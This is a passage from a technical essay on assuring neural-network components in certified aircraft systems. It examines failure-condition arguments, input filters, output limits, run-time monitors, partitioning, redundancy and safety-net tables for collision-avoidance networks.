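| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The GE team chose the network in the last row, which performs better at night than even the network trained only on night pictures. Its loss at night is still four to six times as high as in the other conditions. Because the loss is an average of squared errors, typical errors at night are a little more than twice as large. The loss combines errors in distance and angle, so nobody can convert 15.7 into metres or degrees. A safety engineer would need the average and largest errors for distance and angle separately.

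Neither failure condition listed for the network covers the larger errors at night. ANN-FC-1.1 concerns disturbances missing from the training data, but the training data include 45,118 night pictures, slightly more than for any other condition. ANN-FC-1.2 concerns inputs that the filter rejects, but a filter based on the training data should let night pictures through. Under the team's wider definition, a night-time error large enough to cause incorrect steering is a failure condition, so it belongs on the list.

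Paul and colleagues say that their list is "not exhaustive" and that completing it was outside the project's scope, so the omission is not a mistake in their example. But it shows how easily a list can miss a weakness already visible in the developers' own test results.

The cameras may also cause missing entries. The proposed system has one on the nose and one on each wing, but the training pictures all come from the right wing. Unless the developers add pictures from the other two positions, two of the three networks will receive views unlike any in their training data.

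### Could the team have proved it part by part?

The network is probably small enough to verify. The people who trained it shrank the pictures so they could analyse it with Marabou, a verification tool. Even by the larger count, it has far fewer weights than the taxiing networks that the best verifier handled in the 2026 competition.

A team could therefore use a verifier to find how much each of the 32 units can change the angle. The results would probably not help much, because most units in a network this small are likely to matter, and nobody could say which of them the requirements call for. The GE team gave up on parts because the units have no stated purpose, not because of the network's size, and that reason applies equally to small networks.

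It would be more useful to ask how much an irrelevant object can change the angle. A taxiway sign beside the runway might affect two or three of the 128 boxes. The team could let the values of those boxes vary, keep the rest of a recorded picture fixed, and have the verifier find the largest change in the angle. Repeating this for many pictures and positions would give a bound on the sign's influence near those pictures. Safety engineers could then compare that bound with the autopilot's tolerance.

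This analysis would have to include the software that prepares the pictures. A white sign that covers only 16 of the 256 points in a box can determine the value of the whole box. Suppose it raises that value by 0.64. The average of the 128 values rises by 0.64 ÷ 128 = 0.005, so the software subtracts 0.005 from every value to bring the average back to 0.5. A small sign in one corner therefore changes all 128 inputs to the network. The GE argument places this software outside the component and assumes that somebody verifies it separately. If they check only that the software works as designed, the design's sensitivity to small bright objects may go unnoticed.

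### Is the list complete?

The conclusion does not follow if a failure condition is missing from the list. For example, if wet tarmac shifts the angle by three degrees and nobody has thought of that, nobody will notice that the entry and the safeguard are missing. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that a team has identified every failure condition for a non-deterministic system in a real environment.

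The difficulty depends on how finely the team describes the failures. The runway component passes on just two numbers, and they can only be missing, wrong or late. This list is complete because it leaves out causes. But the safeguard against wrong numbers then has to work for every wrong value, whatever produced it, and the component cannot provide that safeguard itself.

A more detailed list makes mitigation easier. For example, if developers know that tilting causes errors, they can add tilted pictures to the training data. But no one can be sure that a list of causes is complete, since it has the same gaps as a list of learned behaviours. An applicant should therefore keep both the short list, to support the claim of completeness, and the detailed one, to help developers reduce the errors that the downstream equipment has to catch.

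The short list covers only effects that pass through the component's output. The team has to deal separately with other effects, such as overwritten memory, as it would with a proof about the output.

#### The reply from the safety assessment

A defender can reply that the GE argument only makes an existing burden visible, because the applicant already has to produce a complete list for the safety assessment, which must address the whole implementation. The desired behavior also includes the needs that the safety assessment identifies, so an incomplete assessment undermines Intent as well. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, sets a similar standard for safety arguments in general, requiring developers to consider hazards and defeaters so thoroughly that no new information could change the assessment.

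The reply is correct about the burden, but it leaves out a benefit of examining unneeded parts separately. Engineers who search a product for parts without a purpose may find something that the safety assessment missed, as the engineers in the steering example did when they found the reversal for the laboratory bench. If Innocuity rests entirely on the safety assessment, there is no second search, and one omission from the assessment can defeat the arguments for both Intent and Innocuity. The Overarching Properties do not guard against this, because they assume that the safety assessment takes place outside them.

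#### Behaviours in place of parts

An argument about behaviours proves more than Innocuity requires in one respect, because it covers harmful behaviour from needed parts as well as unneeded ones. The team therefore does not have to decide whether a unit that responds to both grass edges and fur is needed, which is a considerable advantage when a network's units have mixed purposes.

The drawback is that a team can complete the argument without noticing that part of the product is unnecessary. In the GE case, for example, the network calculates both the aircraft's angle to the centreline and its distance from it, but the published requirements call only for the angle. Anyone tracing outputs to requirements would notice the gap immediately, and either add a requirement for the distance or remove that output. The list of failure conditions does not reveal this gap, because it refers to both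 numbers together as correction parameters. The gap is probably a simplification in a research example, but in a real product the unnecessary part could be an unused head with two million weights, which the applicant could have deleted instead of having to show that it was harmless.

A careful applicant would therefore remove everything that can easily be traced and removed, and use the failure-condition argument for what remains.

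### The battery monitor

The team's first case was a backup power supply that keeps an aircraft's data recorder running for several minutes after the normal supply fails. One network estimates how much charge its battery holds, and another estimates how far the battery has deteriorated. Better estimates would let the operator avoid unnecessary charging and discharging, and so do maintenance less often.

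For this level D system, Paul and colleagues proposed to support both Innocuity premises by review. Reviewers would confirm that the component's safety assessment correctly identifies all the failure modes and that the requirements mitigate them. The team kept both of these premises but dropped some from its other two arguments, such as the one that the training data contain no malicious samples, because conventional software at level D has no equivalent obligation.

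Working on Innocuity also changed the design. The team paid more attention to failures specific to the networks, and wrote more derived requirements than it would have for conventional level D software. It decided the system needed safeguards around each network, so that no decision would rely on the network's estimate for inputs where it predicts poorly, such as combinations outside the range of the training data.

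Daw and Holloway report that the team established Innocuity for the deterioration network but did not fully establish Intent or Correctness. The data were not representative enough, partly because the public dataset described in the 2023 report covered four batteries and the developers trained both networks on only one of them. The argument for Correctness requires test data that adequately represent the operating conditions, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible to guarantee when those conditions vary continuously.

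This outcome does not fit the 2023 argument, in which Innocuity depends on Correctness. Unless the team has fully shown that the component meets its requirements, it cannot have fully shown that those requirements prevent harm. It can have supported at most the two premises specific to Innocuity. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a team can establish Innocuity separately from Correctness.

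A separate argument would still be possible if conventional software around the network provided all the protection. Suppose the software ignores any estimate outside fixed limits, and a wrong estimate within those limits only causes an unnecessary battery check. The team could then show that the network is harmless without showing that its estimates are accurate. The team would need to show Correctness only for the surrounding software, which it can verify in the usual way.

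### A system that identifies what is plugged in

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies the Overarching Properties to ADIMA, a system that recognises devices connected to an aircraft's shared computers. ADIMA sends a series of currents through a device, measures the voltages, and compares the resulting curve with laboratory data. One network tries to reconstruct the curve, and a large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar device. If the error is small enough, a second network classifies the device. The demonstration used coloured LEDs.

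The safety assessment shows how much a failure condition depends on what the product is for. If ADIMA detects nothing at all, the effect on cabin lighting is harmless because the emergency lights still work. In the emergency lighting itself, the same failure is hazardous. Wrong detections also differ widely in severity:

| Wrong detection | Severity |
|---|---|
| Wrong LED colour | No safety effect |
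| Healthy LED reported as broken | Minor |
| Broken LED reported as healthy | Major |
| Another device treated as an LED | Catastrophic, because of a possible fire |

A single accuracy figure would not show these differences, because a network that is right 99.9% of the time could make all its mistakes in the first row or all of them in the last. An applicant who uses the GE argument should therefore list wrong outputs by consequence and set a separate limit for each.

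Luettig and colleagues identify a third kind of failure, in which the system sends erratic commands to the devices. They attribute it solely to the underlying avionics hardware and leave it to the hardware safety assessment. This is acceptable if that assessment covers the failure, but such handovers are worth checking because each team may assume the other has dealt with the problem.

Luettig and colleagues report that applying the Overarching Properties uncovered several defeaters in the machine-learning technology, and they list mitigating unintended behaviour among the open research questions. Daw and Holloway add that the exercise revealed difficulties in specifying ADIMA's operational design domain and in judging how much of it the tests covered. Other approaches had left both matters implicit. These difficulties directly affect the GE argument's first premise, because a team that cannot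 describe the operating conditions has no firm basis for listing what could go wrong in them.

### Landing guidance, collision avoidance and engine monitoring

The three arguments in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* shared some features, but their strategies differed with the technology and its use. Daw and Holloway summarise what each argument relied on, and the differences suggest where the GE argument would be easiest to apply.

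The collision avoidance network imitates a table that engineers have already validated, so a team can define exactly what counts as a wrong output. The argument combines formal verification with safety nets that operate during flight. As with exhaustive testing, the obvious doubt is whether the argument covers situations between the table's entries.

The argument for the camera-based landing guidance system depends on the quality of the training data, performance measurements, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. There is no table of right answers for every picture. A reviewer could doubt that the dataset contains all the relevant conditions and that the detector would recognise the missing ones. These doubts are linked because developers cannot test the detector on conditions that nobody has thought of.

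The engine monitor combines machine learning with physical models of individual engines, known as digital twins. Part of its evidence comes from transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network trained on one task or dataset to another. A reviewer might ask whether evidence from the original engines still holds for the new one. Physical laws can help identify failure conditions by ruling out some outputs as impossible, such as one that shows an engine recovering from wear without maintenance.

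### Questions for a reviewer

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes the traditional assurance case as a positive argument, in which reasoning steps based on evidence and assumptions support a main claim. A reviewer should instead look for defeaters. Wasson and Holloway assess an argument's form by asking whether the conclusion would follow if all the premises were true, and its content by asking whether the premises are true and whether the evidence supports them. They also stress that an argument makes sense only against a stated set of shared understandings, such as what the key terms mean.

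Applied to an argument from failure conditions, this guidance leads to the following questions:

1. Where does the component begin and end? The reviewer should find out who is responsible for preparing the inputs, acting on the outputs and running the hardware, and look for effects that fall between two teams.

2. Do the arguments for Intent, Correctness and Innocuity use the same requirements and operating conditions? In the GE example, the requirements cover the approach as well as the landing, but the training pictures show an aircraft already on the runway. An argument that counts the approach for one property and leaves it out for another is not sound.

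3. How did the team look for failure conditions, and who else looked? A list from the developers alone is likely to reflect what they had in mind when they collected the data. Pilots, maintenance staff and engineers from similar projects may think of other conditions.

4. Does every poor test result have an entry on the list? The reviewer can check this by going through the test report condition by condition. If the network performs much worse at night, the team should either add a failure condition or show that the larger errors are still within tolerance.

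5. If the aircraft met each requirement exactly as written, would the failure condition be under control? A requirement on the training data seldom passes this test by itself. A limit on the size of the error might, provided that somebody can verify it.

6. What shows that the aircraft meets the requirements? The reviewer needs the evidence for Correctness and the verification results for the downstream equipment. If either is incomplete, the Innocuity claim is incomplete too.

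7. Could the applicant have removed anything that the argument defends? Unused heads, outputs without a requirement and leftover library routines are worth looking for even if the list of failure conditions appears to cover them.

8. What discovery would make the team withdraw its claim? A useful answer names something observable, such as an angle error above half a degree in a condition the list does not mention, and the person who would receive the report.

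## Limiting what an unforeseen behaviour can do

Engineers can limit the damage from a network's unforeseen behaviour by designing the surrounding equipment to catch or tolerate wrong outputs. The argument from failure conditions already depends on such equipment. Each safeguard works only against certain kinds of error, so an applicant usually needs several.

### Input filters

An input filter rejects inputs outside the range for which the team made its claims. For a network with a few numerical inputs, the filter can be a list of limits. If a proof covers speeds up to 80 knots, the filter rejects a reading of 81. Christensen and colleagues use such range checks for their collision avoidance networks, and add that the rest of the system must deal with the rejected inputs. A range check still passes a wrong reading inside the limits, such as 60 knots from a faulty sensor when the true speed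 is 75.

Range checks are little use for pictures, because every pixel in a picture of a snow-covered runway has a normal brightness. Developers instead use a detector that estimates how closely a picture resembles the training data. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that many of these detectors are also built with machine learning, so the applicant may have to justify two networks.

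Paul and colleagues give no detection rate for the filter in their runway system, and they list how to define an abnormal picture as an open problem. An applicant would need to measure how many unfamiliar pictures the filter catches and how many ordinary ones it wrongly rejects. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar pictures and rejects 1% of ordinary ones. At 20 pictures a second, it wrongly rejects one about every five seconds, which is tolerable if the system can rely on the previous angle for a twentieth of a second. The 5% it misses are more serious. If one picture of a snowy runway passes the filter, the next will probably pass too, so the misses may be concentrated in a few landings.

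The detection rate also depends on which unfamiliar pictures the testers used. A filter that rejects 95% of city streets may reject far fewer runways with unusual markings.

Even a perfect filter would not catch a wrong answer to an ordinary picture that was not in the training data. Fenn and colleagues call such inputs surprises and explain that a monitor for them is therefore hard to specify.

### Output limits

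A limit on the output works regardless of what caused the wrong value. Suppose the autopilot never steers by more than 10 degrees, and never changes the steering by more than 1 degree from one picture to the next. An unneeded part that adds 30 degrees can then do no more harm than one that adds 10, and at 20 pictures a second it takes half a second to add those 10 degrees.

Wrong values inside the limits still get through, so the team has to work out how long the aircraft can tolerate them. Suppose the limits keep the aircraft within 3 degrees of the runway's direction. At 50 metres a second, it could still drift sideways at 50 × sin 3° = 2.6 metres a second. Starting from the middle of a runway 45 metres wide, its centre would cross the edge in less than nine seconds, and its outer wheels would cross sooner. Even with the limits, other equipment has to detect the error within a few seconds.

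Some designs correct the output instead of limiting it. Fenn and colleagues discuss software that replaces an estimate with a worst-case value when the network reports high uncertainty. For example, a car could assume the lowest plausible friction between its tyres and the road. This method would not work for the runway angle, which has no safe worst-case value because errors to the left and right are equally dangerous. The method also fails if the network is wrong but reports low uncertainty.

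In another design, software enlarges the boxes that a network draws around obstacles in a picture. The enlargement factor is based on how well the network's boxes overlapped the real objects during training. A mathematical proof guarantees that the larger box contains the whole object for any degree of overlap seen in training. The method doesn't help if the network misses an object completely, because there is no box to enlarge.

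### Run-time monitors and backups

In run-time assurance, a monitor checks for danger while the network is in use and switches to a simpler, trusted backup when necessary. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) proposes this approach to address the DO-178C aim of showing that software has no unintended functions. The network may still have unforeseen behaviours, but the monitor and backup should prevent them from affecting safety.

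Cofer lists four things that a monitor can check. For the runway network, they might work as follows:

| What the monitor checks | Example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Lighting in which the network is known to perform badly | Errors in good lighting |
| Activity inside the network | A pattern of active units that often accompanies errors | Errors with an ordinary pattern |
| Outputs | An angle that does not fit with the previous one | A plausible but wrong angle |
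| State of the aircraft | Distance from the edge of the runway | Danger that develops faster than the backup can respond |

#### A taxiing demonstration

Cofer's team demonstrated the approach on a network that estimates the centreline's position from camera pictures while an aircraft taxis. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline by other means. One adds up GPS velocity measurements, one finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and one adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector uses the monitor with the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Slowing down gives the network time to recover and shortens the braking distance, to about a quarter if the speed halves.

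To simulate dangerous behaviour, the team used badly trained networks. It trained one only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the monitors protect against poor position estimates, which they were built to catch, but weaker evidence that they protect against errors nobody anticipated.

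Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of uncrewed aircraft for urban areas, in which a run-time assurance system operates independently of an autopilot that has no assurance of its own. If necessary, the system can carry out a contingency action automatically or through the pilot.

The choice of backup depends on what the aircraft is doing. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway. But an aircraft travelling at 50 metres a second just after touchdown needs steering until it slows down, so the runway-alignment system would need a backup that can steer.

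#### A lower assurance level for the network

Run-time assurance could also reduce the rigour required for the network itself. Fenn and colleagues explain that, under current practice, a level A function could have a monitor and backup developed to level A and a complex component developed to level C. For a neural network, they attach three conditions:

1. The developers assure the network to at least level C, and have not already claimed the same reduction elsewhere in the design.
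2. The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network can make the monitor fail.

Fenn and colleagues think engineers could meet the third condition by isolating the monitor, but are unsure whether anyone can meet the first two. Level C has since come to look achievable for some applications. The second condition is harder because it requires a complete list of failure conditions and a monitor that detects all of them.

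If the monitor uses the same 128 brightness values as the runway network, a fault in the software that shrinks the pictures could corrupt the input to both at once. That software would therefore need level A assurance too. Giving the monitor its own sensor avoids this dependency.

### Moving the burden to the monitor

Critics can object that run-time assurance only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the monitor and backup work. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Fenn and colleagues warn that deciding when to switch to the backup can involve so much uncertainty that the decision may need machine learning too. The monitor would then be at least as hard to assure as the network.

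The usual reply is that engineers can verify a monitor by conventional means. This is convincing for Cofer's GPS monitor, which does simple arithmetic that engineers can trace to requirements and test. His team also generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

A monitor can also be much less accurate than the network, because it only has to prevent large errors. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, and the monitor's estimate can be wrong by up to 3 metres. The monitor must intervene when its estimate reaches 7 metres, at which point the true distance could be anything from 4 to 10 metres. As long as the network keeps the aircraft within 4 metres, the monitor never intervenes.

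The reply is weaker when no simple measurement reveals the danger. If the network has to spot vehicles on the runway, a camera-based monitor would have to spot them too, which is the task that led the developers to use a network. A radar might solve this, but it would have its own blind spots.

Even when a simple measurement exists, engineers need to know how wrong the network's output can be before the aircraft is in danger. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* describes a way to derive conditions on the network's behaviour for a taxiing aircraft. If the network meets them, the whole system is safe. A monitor can check these conditions during operation, so its specification comes from an analysis of the aircraft instead of the developers' guesses about what might go wrong.

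Run-time assurance is therefore most useful when a separate sensor can measure the danger and the aircraft has time to respond. The FAA-sponsored report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed run-time assurance among other methods and concluded that safety-critical uses of machine learning still need significant advances in assurance and certification.

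### Partitioning

Partitioning gives each program its own area of memory and share of processor time, so surplus code in one program cannot take either from another.

Suppose a computer works in cycles of 50 milliseconds, with 30 for the runway network, 10 for its monitor and 10 for steering. If the network is still running after 30 milliseconds, the operating system suspends it, so the monitor and steering still run on time. Engineers can test such limits by conventional means, for example with a program that deliberately overruns its time or tries to write outside its own area of memory.

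Partitioning does not protect a program from others in the same partition. If the sign-reading head runs before the angle head and uses up the 30 milliseconds, the aircraft gets no angle in that cycle. The team could run the angle head first, or move the sign-reading head to a separate partition that can read the shared layers' results but not change them.

Separate memory areas also do not stop programs on different processor cores from competing for the same memory hardware. Partitioning does not protect against a wrong angle that the network sends on time through the proper channel.

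Designers also have to decide what happens after an error. If Ariane 5's design had stopped only the faulty alignment function instead of the whole processor, the rocket might have kept its flight data.

### Redundancy and shared errors

In the runway-alignment system, each of the three cameras feeds its own filter and network, and the flight management system compares the three sets of outputs. Under Paul and colleagues' requirement FMS-Sys-01, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

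Paul and colleagues call the redundancy "a simple notional example", and a real requirement would need more detail. FMS-Sys-01 doesn't specify how much two outputs must differ to count as disagreeing, or how long a cycle lasts. In ten cycles, an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second travels 25 metres if there are 20 cycles a second, but 500 metres if there is only one. A single cycle of agreement also restarts the count. The requirement requires only an announcement, and one version of the system has no human to respond to it.

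The larger gap is that the system announces nothing when two or three networks agree on the same wrong value. Suppose the true angle is 0 degrees, and "all three disagree" means that no two outputs match:

| Outputs in degrees | Announcement | Majority value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3 | No | Correct |
| 0, 3, 3 | No | Wrong |
| 3, 3, 3 | No | Wrong |
| 0, 2, −3 | Yes, after 10 cycles | None |

How often this happens depends on whether the networks make their errors independently. Suppose each network has a probability p = 0.001 of a serious error during a landing. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two networks err is

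3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. Some of these errors would differ from each other and trigger the announcement.

If 10% of each network's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as snow on the centreline, the probability of a shared error is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 landings. This is more than 30 times the figure for independent errors, and the wrong values are more likely to match. Adding more cameras would not reduce this probability if the same snow affected them too. To show that it is no more than 3 in a million, the team would have to show that no more than 0.3% of each network's errors have a common cause.

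Paul and colleagues do not estimate how often the three networks would err together. They also describe only one network for the task, so the three units might run identical copies and fail together, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did.

Separate training helps only if it gives the networks different weaknesses. The three runway networks trained only on morning, afternoon or overcast pictures all did badly at night, with losses 21 to 67 times as high as in their own training conditions. These losses are averages, so they do not show how often the networks were wrong on the same picture or in the same direction. To measure that, an applicant should run all the networks on the same test pictures and count the errors that coincide.

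Different kinds of sensor protect better, because snow on the runway, for example, does not affect GPS. But connections between the sensors can reintroduce shared errors. In Cofer's taxiing system, the image-processing monitor can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of those two estimates. If the image-processing monitor is wrong at that moment, it passes its error to the other monitors.

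### Safety nets

A safety net pairs a network with a small table that corrects the network's output for every input it gets wrong. The two collision avoidance systems that Christensen and colleagues tested on every input work this way. One system advises turns, and the other advises climbs and descents. Each replaces a much larger reference table, which gives the correct advice for every point on a grid of possible situations.

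Christensen and colleagues divided each system among several small networks, then trained and tested each network on every entry in its part of the reference table. The aim was for each network to memorise its entries, since the table contains every input the network will ever receive. Testing on the training data is normally bad practice because a network that has memorised the data can still fail on new inputs.

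| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The two systems therefore need about 5 and 223 MiB, compared with at least 4,096 MiB for a pure table. A current flight management computer has 512 MB. A more compact file format could cut the second system's total to an estimated 20 MiB. Both systems respond well within the one-second cycle of collision avoidance systems, although the timings come from a workstation, not aircraft hardware.

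#### What "zero by construction" covers

EASA's guidance asks applicants to bound how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Christensen and colleagues argue that this gap is zero by construction for a safety net, because the developers have checked every permitted input and corrected every error. This holds even for a badly trained network, though it needs a larger table of corrections.

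The proposed third issue of the guidance splits this objective into one part that applies before training and one that applies after. Safety nets meet the later part, but the bounds from statistical theory are still too loose to meet the earlier one.

"Zero" means the system agrees with the reference table at every grid point. If the reference table contains bad advice, the safety net reproduces it. The result also depends on the program that searches the stored answers, and on the aircraft's computer giving the same answers as the workstation. When two pieces of advice have almost equal scores, a rounding difference could change the network's choice, so the team should repeat the full check on the aircraft's computer.

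#### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are seldom exactly at a grid point, so the system uses the nearest one. In the turning system, the grid has a point every 9 degrees for the direction of the other aircraft, so rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 40,000 feet away, this is a sideways error of about 3,100 feet. The distances on the grid are only 25 feet apart at very close range, but at long range there is no point between 40,000 and 48,000 feet.

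The original system instead blends the scores of neighbouring grid points. A safety net can therefore agree with the original at every grid point but give different advice between them. Safety evidence for the original, such as simulated encounters, does not automatically apply to the safety net, so an applicant would have to repeat the simulations with rounding.

The earlier version of the safety net divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used formal tools to cover the space between the points. If the tools could not confirm that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout a box, the system used the table for that box. This guarantee is stronger, but it covers only fixed speeds and the moment of closest approach.

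#### How much assurance the network still needs

Fenn and colleagues point out that this earlier design has only one source of advice for each input, so it lacks the protection of a separate backup. The network needs the same assurance level as the whole function, because nothing else checks its advice when there is no stored correction. They say the reason to use a network when a correct table already exists is that it saves memory and power.

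The same criticism applies to the newer design, but the exhaustive check addresses much of it. The developers know in advance that the network's advice matches the table at every point where the system will use it. They still have to assure the rounding, the search for stored answers and the choice between table and network, all of which are conventional software.

#### Which problems are small enough

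The method requires a reference answer for every input and few enough inputs to check them all. The simplified turning system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet a second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full specification, which includes speeds up to about 1,000 feet a second, would have about 1.2 billion points for each network. If 40 networks still got 99.65% of the points right, the system would need to store about 168 million corrections. At 21 bytes each, even in the more compact format, these would take up 3.5 GB, about seven times the memory of the flight management computer. Better compression or more accurate networks might make the full system fit, but the published sizes do not show that it would.

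The runway network is far beyond this limit. Even if each of its 128 brightness values could take only ten levels, it would have 10¹²⁸ possible inputs, and no table gives the correct angle for each of them.
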